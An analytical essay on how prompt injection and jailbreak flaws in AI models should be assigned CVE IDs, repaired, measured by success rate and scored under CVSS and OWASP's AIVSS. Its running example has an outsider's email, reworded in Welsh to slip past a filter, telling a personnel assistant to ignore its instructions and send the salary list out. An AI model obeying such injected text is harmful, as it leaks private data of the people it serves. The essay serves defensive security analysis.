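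The sticker is an exploitable instance if the detector is part of a product with a rule that the sticker breaks. The current rules for CNAs usually exclude physical attacks unless the product has a security feature, claim or policy that defends against them. This exclusion probably doesn't apply to the sticker, though a CNA might argue that it does. The examples given for the exclusion involve theft, damage and access to a machine's hardware, whereas the sticker supplies an input through a camera meant to receive inputs.

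A flaw in Windows Hello, Microsoft's biometric login, is a close parallel. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-26644* describes how an attacker at the machine could use adversarial input to pass as someone else. The record names a version of Windows 10 and cites CWE-1039, which connects the instance to the general weakness. The policy is obvious, as it was for Face ID, whereas the general-purpose detectors in the CVE-tee example had no such policy of their own.

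The jailbreak phrase is the least settled case. CERT/CC put two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' services into a single note, but the CVE rules seem to call for separate IDs, because each developer could train its model to refuse the phrase, or filter it out, without the others doing anything. The attacker supplies the phrase, so it is not code that the services share. If some of the services ran the same model, a CNA could reasonably give those services one ID, but it would have to treat the model's learned numbers as "code", a term the rules do not define.

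Whether the phrase should get any IDs depends on the second question. If a CNA regards a developer's content rules as a security policy, it could end up assigning one ID per affected service. Otherwise it would assign none, because flaws without a security impact should not count as vulnerabilities. The similar behaviour of so many models would still be worth recording as a weakness, but the CWE has no clear place for it. MITRE steers jailbreaks away from CWE-1427, and CWE-1039 mentions them only as an example.

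The assistant that leaks files passes all four parts of the test, and EchoLeak is a real example. In such cases the supplier can often make the necessary change outside the model. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of components for building AI agents, had a safeguard meant to get the user's consent before an agent ran commands on a computer. According to GCVE, prompt injection could bypass it in versions before 0.8.0. Amazon could repair the safeguard without first producing a model that ignores malicious text. The model's tendency to follow such text remains a weakness, and another product built on the same model may have its own exploitable instance.

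### When a new wording defeats the repair

Suppose an outsider emails the personnel department and tells its AI assistant to ignore its instructions and send the salary list to an outside address. The assistant sends it. The supplier releases version 2 with a filter that blocks emails containing such phrases. The attacker translates the message into Welsh, and the assistant sends the list again.

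One can argue that the supplier now has a new vulnerability. Version 2 stops the original email, and the CVE record lists that version as fixed. Customers who installed it have closed the item, and their scanners find nothing wrong. A new ID would show them that version 2 is also unsafe. The current rules allow a CNA to treat the insecurity left by an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability. Apple's repeated entries for Face ID may be an example, though it is unclear whether the later attacks were new.

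The attacker can produce endless wordings. A literal reading of the 2020 definition of "independently fixable" would give each one its own ID, since a filter can block one sentence and leave another. Security teams do not count ordinary exploits this way. An attacker can trigger the same buffer overflow with 300 letter As or 300 letter Bs, but no one would assign an ID to each input.

This comparison supports the view that the old vulnerability remains. The Welsh email extracts the same list from the same assistant by the same route. If a patch for an overflow rejected only the exact file in the finder's report, analysts would say the supplier had failed to repair it. The rules also let a CNA keep the existing ID, and recommend updating the record when important information changes. If the CNA can't tell whether the supplier could fix the two attacks separately, it should use one ID. However,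 staff may overlook a change to a record they closed months ago, and the supplier may never be able to close it permanently.

A third view is that the failed repair is evidence about the whole class of products. If reworded prompts keep working against suppliers with different models and filters, separate CVE records will not show what the failures have in common. MITRE describes the shared cause in CWE-1427, and designers can learn more from that entry than from another CVE ID. For example, they can learn that an assistant that reads strangers' emails should not also have access to the salary list. But a customer running version 2 cannot learn from the CWE entry that version 2 leaks. A single failed filter is also poor evidence about the class, since the supplier may have written a bad filter.

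The third view is compatible with either of the others, because the same failure can be an instance in one product and evidence of a weakness in many. Of the other two, the second is more convincing when only the wording of the attack changes, because the route from a stranger's email to the salary list is part of the product, whatever words the attacker chooses. A CNA may still have a practical reason to issue a second ID if many customers have relied on the first fix, and the rules encourage it to explain how the two are related. If the attacker instead hid the instruction in a calendar invitation that the assistant read through a separate component, that would be a new vulnerability, because the supplier could close either route without closing the other.

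How easily a new wording defeats a repair depends on where the supplier makes the repair. MITRE's program for comparing CWE entries is safe from rewording once it accepts only identifiers, because users can no longer enter a sentence in any language. In another of MITRE's examples, an assistant has a secret token in its system prompt and reveals it to a user who asks. The developer adds an instruction not to repeat the token. MITRE considers the risk "significantly mitigated", but also suggests redesigning the product so that the prompt contains no secret. A user might persuade the assistant to ignore the new instruction, but couldn't extract a token that the prompt doesn't contain. Likewise, the Welsh email would fail if the personnel assistant could not send messages outside the company.

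Jailbreaks are harder to count because there is no such route to close. The user is allowed to talk to the model, and the model's answer is the violation. A CNA could treat each technique, such as role-playing or writing the request in code, as a separate vulnerability, because a developer might train a model to resist one technique while another still worked. A reworded role-play would then fall under the existing ID. But attackers combine techniques, and analysts will disagree about when a variation counts as a new technique. The rules favour a single ID in doubtful cases, and for a jailbreak that ID could remain open for as long as the service exists.

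## What would it mean to fix a trained model?

An ID for a jailbreak could stay open indefinitely, partly because nobody has agreed on what would close it. *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response*, a CERT/CC page comparing AI with phones, web applications and other kinds of system, says it is not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability might mean for AI.

Fixing ordinary software usually means correcting faulty lines of code, but a trained model has no such lines. Its answers all depend on the same large set of numbers, so an engineer who changes them to prevent one bad answer will change other answers too. The same request can also produce different answers, so engineers have to test a repair by measuring how often the attack still succeeds, and that rate may be low without being zero.

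A repair can also make a different failure more likely. In *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Hoffman (2022) give the example of software that looks for tanks in photographs. A defence against patterns that hide a tank may make it easier to alter a picture so that the software finds a tank where there is none. They describe the evidence for such trade-offs as early.

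Recent models still improve unevenly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 resisted prompt injection better than any earlier Claude model on one external benchmark, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic had trained a new model rather than applied a single repair, so the results don't prove that the better resistance caused the worse answers. A supplier still has to repeat its old tests after every update to find out whether anything got worse.

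### Changing the model

A supplier can respond to a flaw by changing the model's weights, through retraining, fine-tuning, adversarial training or the removal of learned data. It can also leave the model unchanged and add filters or limit what the system can do, or it can withdraw the model from use.

| Response | Evidence that it worked | Fix or mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Old and new attacks fail, and ordinary performance holds up | Fix if bad data caused the flaw; otherwise usually a mitigation |
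| Fine-tuning | Fewer attacks succeed, without more refusals of honest requests | Mitigation |
| Adversarial training | Attacks designed against the new model fail | Mitigation |
| Removing learned data | Nobody can recover the data from the model | Fix if the developer retrains without the data; otherwise a mitigation |
| Input and output filters | The filters stop attacks and pass honest requests | Mitigation |
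| Limiting what the system may do | The harmful action is impossible, whatever the model produces | Fix for the product, mitigation for the model's weakness |
| Withdrawing the model | No copy is still running | Fix |

Retraining means correcting the data or the training method and training the model again. It works best when the developer knows which data caused the flaw. For example, if an attacker slipped in examples that taught the model to obey a secret phrase, the developer can remove them and retrain. But nobody knows which examples to remove to make a model immune to adversarial inputs, so a retrained model may still be fooled, though by different inputs.

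Retraining can also cost too much. According to Lohn and Hoffman, OpenAI found a bug affecting GPT-3, an early large language model, but decided it was not critical enough to justify the estimated $4.6 million for retraining. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), the report of a workshop that Spring helped to organise, adds that retraining a model for security may make it worse at its ordinary tasks.

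Fine-tuning is much cheaper, because the developer needs a smaller set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant ignores instructions hidden in emails. The usual side effect is that the model also refuses honest requests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, in cybersecurity tests of its programming tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than the previous version but also refused more requests it should have accepted. Testers therefore need to measure how often a model refuses each kind of request, because a model could stop every attack by refusing everything.

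Fixing a model is also harder when customers have tailored it to their own data. Lohn and Hoffman point out that one user's version may have a flaw that other versions lack. Even if the original model passes the supplier's tests, a customer's version may not be safe. The customer's security team also can't check the file against a published digital fingerprint, as it would with an ordinary patch, because every tailored copy has a different one.

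Adversarial training was the main defence that CERT/CC recommended for classifiers in VU#425163. The developer looks for the model's numbers θ that minimise

E[ max L(f(θ, x + δ), y) ],

where x is an input, y is its correct label, and L measures how wrong the model's answer f is. The maximum is over all the changes δ that the developer allows the imagined attacker to make, and E averages the result over the training examples. In effect, the developer attacks the model at every step and then trains it on whatever worked. This takes far more computing than ordinary training. The resulting protection is also limited to the kinds of change the developer considered, and even there the search may have missed the most damaging one.

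Lohn and Hoffman describe the winning entry in a competition to make image classifiers more robust. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 79% to 62%, even with additional training on more than a billion images, and attacks still succeeded more than half of the time. An owner who faces few attackers might reasonably decide not to install such a patch.

Removing learned data, often called unlearning, is a response to data leakage. If a model has memorised a customer's messages, the developer can retrain it without them, which is a true fix. Adjusting the existing model until it no longer reproduces the messages takes less computation, but the information may still be in the model even when ordinary questions no longer retrieve it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) lists unlearning among the areas in which researchers keep breaking published defences. A supplier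 that has only adjusted the model should therefore call the change a mitigation unless it has strong evidence that nobody can get the data back.

### Changing the rest of the system

An input filter checks a request before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Suppliers can update filters without touching the model. But many filters are themselves trained models that an attacker can fool, and strict ones block legitimate work. Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" for the filters on Claude Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks than its predecessors, and accepted that they would block some harmless uses. Even so, Anthropic had reduced mistaken blocks since the launch of Fable 5.

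Filters are only one option. Spring and colleagues listed five places in an ML system where an operator can weaken an attack without changing the model: the environment, the sensor, a monitor that watches the system as it runs, the software upstream of the model, and the software downstream. They had computer vision in mind, but these options also apply to the personnel assistant that emailed the salary list to a stranger.

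The employer could change the environment by giving the assistant a mailbox that outsiders cannot write to. The program that collects the mail, which is the nearest thing to a sensor, could discard text that a human reader would not see. A monitor could alert staff when the assistant opens the salary list just after reading an outsider's message. Upstream software could filter suspicious emails, and downstream software could refuse to send anything outside the company.

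David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), puts most weight on the last kind of measure. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C recommends conventional safeguards that limit a system's actions, and warns against relying only on trying to keep malicious text away from the model. A simple rule, from a discussion between two other people on X, is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email could not open a salary list that the stranger isn't allowed to see.

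Microsoft's FIDES uses a related principle called information flow control, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Such systems generally label each piece of data by source and sensitivity, keep the labels attached as the data moves, and block forbidden combinations. They decide what to block by fixed rules, so an attacker can't get past a block by persuading the model.

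Such a limit can be a fix for the product, but it only mitigates the model's weakness. The model would still follow a stranger's instructions, but if the assistant can no longer send data outside the company by any route, the product no longer has the vulnerability in the CVE record, and the supplier can fairly call that vulnerability fixed.

Limiting a model's actions makes it less useful, since a manager may have good reasons to ask about an outsider's email and the salary list together. Such limits also cannot protect the model's answer. David C describes a recruitment system that asks a model whether each candidate's CV meets the requirements. A candidate could hide text in the CV telling the model to approve it. This would work even if the model had no access to files or email, because the candidate wants to change the model's recommendation.

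### Withdrawing the model

Retiring a vulnerable system counts as a fix under the definition Spring and colleagues used. It is also the most certain fix, at least for an organisation that controls every copy. Musser and colleagues wrote that developers and deployers may be more likely to leave a system online despite its known vulnerabilities if no complete patch exists. They advised organisations to decide in advance how they would choose between taking a system or feature offline and leaving it running with mitigations.

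The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was a rare case of a model being withdrawn over a jailbreak. Anthropic called the US government's order a "misunderstanding", according to New Kerala's *Suspension directives of Fable and Mythos 5 by the US regime* (2026). Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers. The warning is plausible, because researchers keep finding jailbreaks in even the best-protected models, though Anthropic had a commercial interest in making it.

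By September Anthropic was offering Fable 5.1 for general use. It reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, a more practical standard than requiring that no jailbreak exist. Deployers also have a less drastic option. The employer could switch off the assistant's email access and still use it to answer questions about holiday rules.

### From 60% to 2%

Suppose the assistant's supplier fine-tunes the model, and the success rate of an emailed attack falls from 60% to 2% per try. Before the update, an attacker who made five independent tries had about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. After it, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is

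1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

An attacker who sent 50 emails would still have a 64% chance of getting the salary list. To have the old 99% chance, the attacker would need to send about 230. The attack takes more than 40 times as much work after the update, which is a large improvement, but sending email costs almost nothing.

The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the chance of success in the next. If they aren't, the calculated chance may be too high or too low. If the model always responds to a particular email in the same way, sending it 50 times is no better than sending it once. But an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts.

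Differences between targets also matter. Imagine that half of all employers have set up the assistant so that the attack never works, while at the other half it works 4% of the time. The average is still 2%, but the chance of success in 50 tries against an employer chosen at random is

½ × (1 − 0.96⁵⁰) ≈ 0.44.

Tests of real models show a similar pattern. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, against attackers who adapted their prompt injections. The attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, they would have succeeded about 38% of the time with ten and 99% with a hundred. Some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others, so the attackers quickly succeeded in the easy ones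 and then made slower progress.

Assuming independence therefore probably makes the 64% forecast too high, but the measured results are hardly reassuring. Opus 4.5 was also better than its competitors at the time. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of up to 92% against models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

At 2% per try, an attacker can expect one success for every 50 tries, whether or not the tries are independent. An attacker who sends one email to each of 10,000 employers can expect about 200 salary lists, down from 6,000 before the update.

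### When to close a report

CERT/CC's notes on jailbreaks give little idea of how well the repairs worked. For the Time Bandit jailbreak, CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI "has mitigated this vulnerability", but it described no test and gave no success rate from before or after the repair. In its note on the two jailbreaks that affected many companies, CERT/CC wrote that various suppliers had changed their services "to prevent the jailbreak". A deployer cannot tell from either note whether an attacker now always fails or only usually fails.

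An attack's success rate is more useful with a description of the system, because the same model can resist prompt injection in one product and be vulnerable in another. VentureBeat reported that prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

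The method of counting matters too. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts against its browser extension in each test environment and calculated the percentage that succeeded. A result of 1% could mean that one attempt succeeded in every environment, or that every attempt succeeded in one environment out of a hundred. PYMNTS described Anthropic's 1% rate as a "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem".

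Even a test in which every attack fails leaves some doubt. Anthropic's later model, Opus 5, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the true success rate per scenario were p, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)¹²⁹, which is 5% when p is about 2.3%, so a tester could not confidently rule out a rate of 2%. The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of what attackers will try, but real attackers look for whatever the testers left out. Opus 5 is still a clear advance. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

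The success rate low enough to justify closing a report depends on the harm the attack does and the number of tries an attacker gets. A rate of 2% may be acceptable if the attack only makes a summary rhyme, but not if it reveals everyone's salary. Suppose the employer will accept a 1% chance of a leak from an attacker who sends 50 emails. The success rate per email must then be no higher than about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need to see about 15,000 independent tries fail in a row.

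Reducing the number of tries may be easier. If a monitor detects the attack and blocks the sender after five emails, the chance of success at 2% per email falls from 64% to about 10%. This helps less if the attacker can use many addresses, or can perfect the email in private on a copy of the model.

A sensible rule would be to close a report as fixed only when the harmful action has become impossible in the product. If the supplier has only made the attack less likely to work, the report should stay open, marked as mitigated, with the success rate, the number of tries, the settings and the date. The date is necessary because the next update may change the result. Staff would dislike having more open reports, but they could see from them what risk remains.

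### Can an unfixable flaw be a vulnerability?

Some suppliers and security teams regard a flaw that nobody can remove as a limitation of the technology, not a vulnerability. OpenAI partly relied on this reasoning when it excluded model issues from its bug bounty. The UK government reasons similarly about flaws it discovers. According to Lohn and Hoffman, it does not disclose flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", because it sees "no security benefit" in fixing one of many. The argument assumes that nobody can remove the flaw and that a flaw nobody can remove is not a vulnerability.

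David C supports the first claim for prompt injection by comparing it with SQL injection. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database its command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Current language models receive everything as one stream of text, with no equivalent separation. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older type of flaw in which an attacker tricks a privileged program into misusing its powers, and concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. The argument is about how today's models work, so it might not apply to a future design that kept instructions and data apart.

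Experiments have mostly supported David C's pessimism. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The original tests had largely used fixed collections of old attacks, or automated attacks not designed for the defence being tested.

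Defences may still be useful despite these results. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and tested each defence separately, whereas a careful company would combine several. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* likewise concludes that defences inside the model or its input and output offer no guarantee, but are valuable as one layer among several. By November 2026, few attacks still succeeded on some benchmarks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), from Google DeepMind, nevertheless found prompt injection "quite far from solved", because more capable models can also devise more complex attacks.

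NIST went further in June 2026, when it announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof, in Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), adapts Kurt Gödel's theorem that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unproved. Vassilev considers a checker that accepts a statement only when given a proof it can verify, and applies it to statements of the form "no program of n bits or fewer can output the prompt x".

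There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and Vassilev argues that a policy must forbid infinitely many prompts, so the statement is true of some forbidden prompts. If the checker could verify it for one of them, someone could write a program that searched through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, then output the first prompt for which the checker accepted a proof. The program would need to contain the number n, but this takes only about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits for n = 1,000,000. The rest of the program has a fixed length, so for large n the whole program is shorter than n bits. It would output a prompt that no program of n bits or fewer can output, which is a contradiction. The checker therefore cannot verify the statement for any x.

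However, the unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would stop it. A filter can block a prompt without knowing that length. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the proof does not establish this. MITRE's example program, which accepts only "CWE-" followed by digits, is a counterexample to the broadest version of the claim, because an attacker cannot phrase a harmful request in that format.

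NIST's conclusion may still be right about chatbots that must accept almost any text and answer most of it. The better evidence for this comes from experiments such as those of Nasr and colleagues. Vassilev also says that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a successful prompt and leaves room to strengthen defences. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026), which presents another impossibility result, similarly warns against concluding that defence is futile.

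Even if the first claim is correct, the second doesn't follow. Under CERT/CC's definition, a flaw that lets someone violate a security policy is a vulnerability even if no one can prevent the violation. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete remedy, but still calls it a "class of vulnerability" in the same article. Security teams have also recognised hardware flaws as vulnerabilities when the repairs were incomplete and had drawbacks. Lohn and Hoffman mention Spectre and Meltdown, two vulnerabilities in computer processors. Fixes for them took a long time to arrive and made the machines slower.

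Cryptography offers a better way to separate limitations from vulnerabilities. Every hash function must have collisions, because there are more possible files than fingerprints. This is an inherent limitation, which secure hash functions share with MD5. MD5 became vulnerable because researchers learned to find its collisions with little computation. Finding one in an ideal hash function with fingerprints of the same length would take about 2⁶⁴ computations, or 18 billion billion.

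The same distinction applies to models. Some input that defeats a model may always exist, but security depends on how hard it is to find. Nasr and colleagues write that a defence which a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours does not provide security in the cryptographer's sense. In NIST's announcement, Vassilev likewise sets the goal of making new exploits take more resources to find than attackers have. An assistant that reveals the salary list once in every 50 emails falls far short of that goal.

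When cryptographic algorithms were broken, the industry retired them. It replaced DES, an encryption standard in which researchers found weaknesses in the early 1990s, and moved from MD5 to other hash functions. Nobody can yet replace language models with something that does the same work and cannot be fooled. But organisations can stop using a technique for one purpose and keep it for others, as the IETF did when it ruled out MD5 for digital signatures but not for every kind of message authentication. David C similarly advises that a system may not be a good use for a language model if it cannot tolerate the risk that remains after mitigation.

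"Limitation" is therefore a fair description of language models' general tendency to follow instructions in whatever they read. It is a poor excuse for a product whose maker let such a model read strangers' emails and open the salary list, since the maker can reverse that decision. The term is easier to defend for jailbreaks of a general-purpose chatbot, where the forbidden answer is itself the harm and the supplier has no separate power to remove from the model. Even then, customers need to know about the flaw. Lohn and Hoffman worry that if governments and suppliers keep quiet about systems they consider inherently vulnerable, users will not know what risks they have accepted. They recommend that disclosures concentrate on mitigations and reach users as well as suppliers.

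## Why does CVSS give model flaws extreme scores?

Customers who learn of a flaw also need to know how serious it is, so advisories include a CVSS score. Spring and colleagues calculated a trial score of 10.0, the maximum, for VU#425163, CERT/CC's note on classifiers trained by gradient descent. The same method gives 5.3 if the classifier only sorts photographs.

### The calculation

FIRST maintains CVSS, and Spring and colleagues used version 3.1. Its main output is the base score, which covers the qualities of a vulnerability that stay the same over time and across users. According to the *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, this score "assumes the reasonable worst case impact across different deployed environments". Scores of 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

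An analyst chooses a value for each of eight metrics. Four describe how easy the attack is: how close the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether anyone other than the attacker must act. Three describe the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. Most values have a numerical weight.

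| Metric | Values and weights | VU#425163 | Photo sorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low 0.77, high 0.44 | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (the last two rise if scope changes) | None | None |
| User interaction | None 0.85, required 0.62 | None | None |
| Scope | Unchanged or changed | Changed | Unchanged |
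| Confidentiality | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 | None | None |
| Integrity | As above | High | Low |
| Availability | As above | High | None |

For VU#425163, Spring and colleagues reasoned that an attacker could plausibly fool a classifier over a network and automate the attack, without needing an account or anyone's help. They marked the scope as changed because a fooled classifier can change the behaviour of the car or robot that contains it. They set integrity to high because the attack corrupts the algorithm's results, and availability to high because a misled car might crash. They set confidentiality to none.

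The formula first combines the three kinds of harm into one number, s:

s = 1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.8064.

When scope changes, the impact is

7.52 × (s − 0.029) − 3.25 × (s − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 5.76.

Exploitability is a constant multiplied by the four weights for ease of attack:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89.

The formula adds the impact and exploitability subscores, then multiplies the total by 1.08 because scope has changed. The result is about 10.42, which CVSS caps at 10.0. The score would still have been 10.0 if Spring and colleagues had also found a loss of confidentiality.

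If the classifier instead belongs to an online service that sorts holiday photographs into albums, an attacker can make it file a picture of a dog under "beaches". Exploitability is still 3.89, but the only harm is a slight loss of integrity, so s is 0.22. With scope unchanged, the impact is 6.42 × 0.22, or about 1.41. The total is just under 5.30, which CVSS rounds up to 5.3.

The learning algorithm and the attack are the same in both calculations. The 4.7-point difference comes entirely from what the owner uses the classifier for, and neither an algorithm nor a general-purpose model determines that use.

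### Two readings of the 10.0

Spring and colleagues thought the score was probably unreasonable, or at least out of line with the scores of other vulnerabilities. They thought this was more likely because CVSS was unsuited to the flaw than because the flaw was particularly bad. An algorithm has so many possible uses that an analyst can't easily say which worst case is "reasonable". People had also complained that CVSS worked poorly for industrial control systems, medical devices and robots, so machine learning might be another example of a known problem. The researchers preferred SSVC, a decision-tree method that some of them had created.

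Spring and colleagues expected most CVE IDs for trained models, including the one for their T-shirt example, to receive CVSS scores above 9.0. They worried that a large influx of such scores would create difficulties for the staff who decide which reports to handle first.

Another explanation is that the flaw deserves its score, because some neural networks trained by gradient descent control machines that can kill people. Such networks are also very widely used, and nobody knows how to make them immune, but neither fact affects a CVSS base score. That score is the same whether a vulnerability affects ten systems or ten million, and whether or not a fix exists. This explanation therefore depends on finding a product in which a remote attacker could do that much damage.

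Spring and colleagues took the network attack from one kind of use and the crash from another, and did not describe a single use that has both. In the Tesla demonstration, researchers put stickers on the road, which nobody can do over a network. CVSS has no obvious attack vector value for a sticker, since the attacker neither touches the car nor logs into it. If an analyst chooses "local" and leaves the other values unchanged, the score falls to 9.0. If the analyst chooses "physical" instead, it falls to 7.3.

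The T-shirt's score depends on similar choices. Missing an intruder is a serious loss of integrity for the detector. If the analyst counts no harm beyond the detector, the shirt scores 6.2 as a local attack and 4.6 as a physical one, both well below the predicted 9.0.

A score of 10.0 could still be fair for a particular product, such as a delivery robot that takes its pictures from an internet feed strangers can alter. But it is misleading as a single score for all products that use the algorithm. CVSS has a procedure for a similar problem with software libraries, whose authors can't foresee every use. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* advises them to score a reasonable worst case, and analysts to recalculate the score for each product that contains the library. Deployers can also adjust a score with environmental metrics, which describe their own systems. For example, a factory that shows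 a classifier only its own pictures could lower the score considerably.

This procedure would work for VU#425163 if someone had a list of the affected products. Nobody does, so most readers would see only the 10.0. The fault is therefore partly in CVSS, which requires a single worst case, and partly in the decision to score an algorithm at all.

### What version 4.0 changes

CVSS 4.0, released in 2023, replaces the scope metric with separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems. An analyst can now record a classifier's wrong answer separately from the resulting crash of the car that uses it. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the resulting six impact metrics and a finer division of user interaction into none, passive and active. A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions in the target that must hold for the attack to work.

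FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification for version 4.0, keeps the worst-case rule. If an analyst leaves the threat and environmental metrics blank, FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) assigns them the values of highest severity, so the flaw is scored as if criminals were already exploiting it. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* explains that suppliers publish a base score for an unmitigated system, which customers are supposed to refine.

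VU#425163 still scores above 9.0 in version 4.0 if the analyst records high harm to the classifier's integrity and to the car's integrity and availability. The photo sorter's score rises from 5.3 to 6.9, but falls to 5.5 if the analyst notes that only a demonstration of the attack exists. Version 4.0 therefore narrows the gap between the two uses, mostly by raising the harmless one's score.

Attacks that only sometimes work are still hard to score. For example, the success rate of the emailed attack on the salary list fell from 60% to 2% after fine-tuning. In version 3.1, the leak scores 7.5 if the attack's complexity is low and 5.9 if it is high. An analyst might reasonably change the complexity from low to high after the fine-tuning, but a further drop to 0.02% couldn't lower the score again because there is no third value. Version 4.0 lets analysts use the attack requirements metric for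 attacks that may need several tries. That metric also has only two values, so it can't distinguish an attack that works every other time from one that works once in 5,000 attempts.

A more basic gap in CVSS is its handling of harmful content. When a chatbot tells its user how to make a weapon, an analyst who takes the impact metrics literally will choose "none" for all of them, which gives a score of zero in both version 3.1 and version 4.0. An analyst who counts the forbidden answer as a loss of integrity will get 5.3 or 7.5 in version 3.1, depending on how serious the loss seems. Version 4.0 adds two ways to record danger to human safety. One is a supplemental metric, which under FIRST's rules never changes the score. The other is an environmental value for physical injury, which the deployer sets rather than the supplier. It suits a car that crashes better than a text that someone might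 later misuse.

Experienced organisations can disagree even about a plain data leak. Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database gave EchoLeak scores 1.8 points apart, with 1.1 points coming from the change of scope and 0.7 from the slight loss of integrity.

### A test on 56 attacks

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether existing methods could distinguish between attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types, and had three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) score them with CVSS, SSVC, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating. The researchers then averaged the scores and checked the reasoning themselves.

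Many of the metrics hardly varied. The attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks, and most attacks needed no privileges. Among the CVSS metrics, only attack complexity varied much within each type of attack. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that the existing methods were inadequate and proposed adding success rates, the sensitivity of a model's training data, and harms such as misinformation.

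The published CVSS scores vary more than this conclusion implies. The eight prompt injections score from 5.9 (Medium) to 9.3 (Critical). The eight jailbreaks by attackers without access to the model's internals are listed at 5.4 to 8.2, but three of those scores do not match the metric values printed beside them. Under the CVSS formula, two attacks listed at 7.2 should score 5.8, and one listed at 5.4 should score 3.7. The corrected scores range from 3.7 (Low) to 8.2 (High).

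Low variation also does not prove that a metric is useless. If nearly all attacks on online chatbots arrive over a network, "network" is the right answer for nearly all of them. The study had no independent measure of how dangerous each attack was, so it could not show whether the scores ranked the attacks correctly.

Using AI systems as raters is another weakness. As a check, the researchers had the systems score nine older vulnerabilities that people had already scored, and the combined CVSS values matched the human ones exactly in seven cases. But the human scores were public, so the systems may have learned them in training. On the new attacks, Llama 3.2 at first misread the user interaction metric, counting the attacker as the user who had to act. GPT-4o gave two attacks identical scores under the OWASP method and changed them when the researchers asked for distinct ones. The study reports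 no statistic for how well the three systems agreed.

### Scores designed for AI

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of web security risks, has developed a scoring system for AI agents called AIVSS. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It starts from a CVSS 4.0 base score, B, and adds to it according to what the agent can do. An assessor gives 0, 0.5 or 1 to each of ten factors, including the agent's freedom to act without approval, the power of its tools, its memory, and how unpredictable it is. If F is the sum of these factors, OWASP's formula is

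AIVSS = [B + (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T] × M.

T is 1 for a flaw that attackers are exploiting, 0.97 for one that someone has demonstrated, and 0.5 for a theoretical one. M is 1 if there are no effective mitigations, 0.83 if mitigations are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong.

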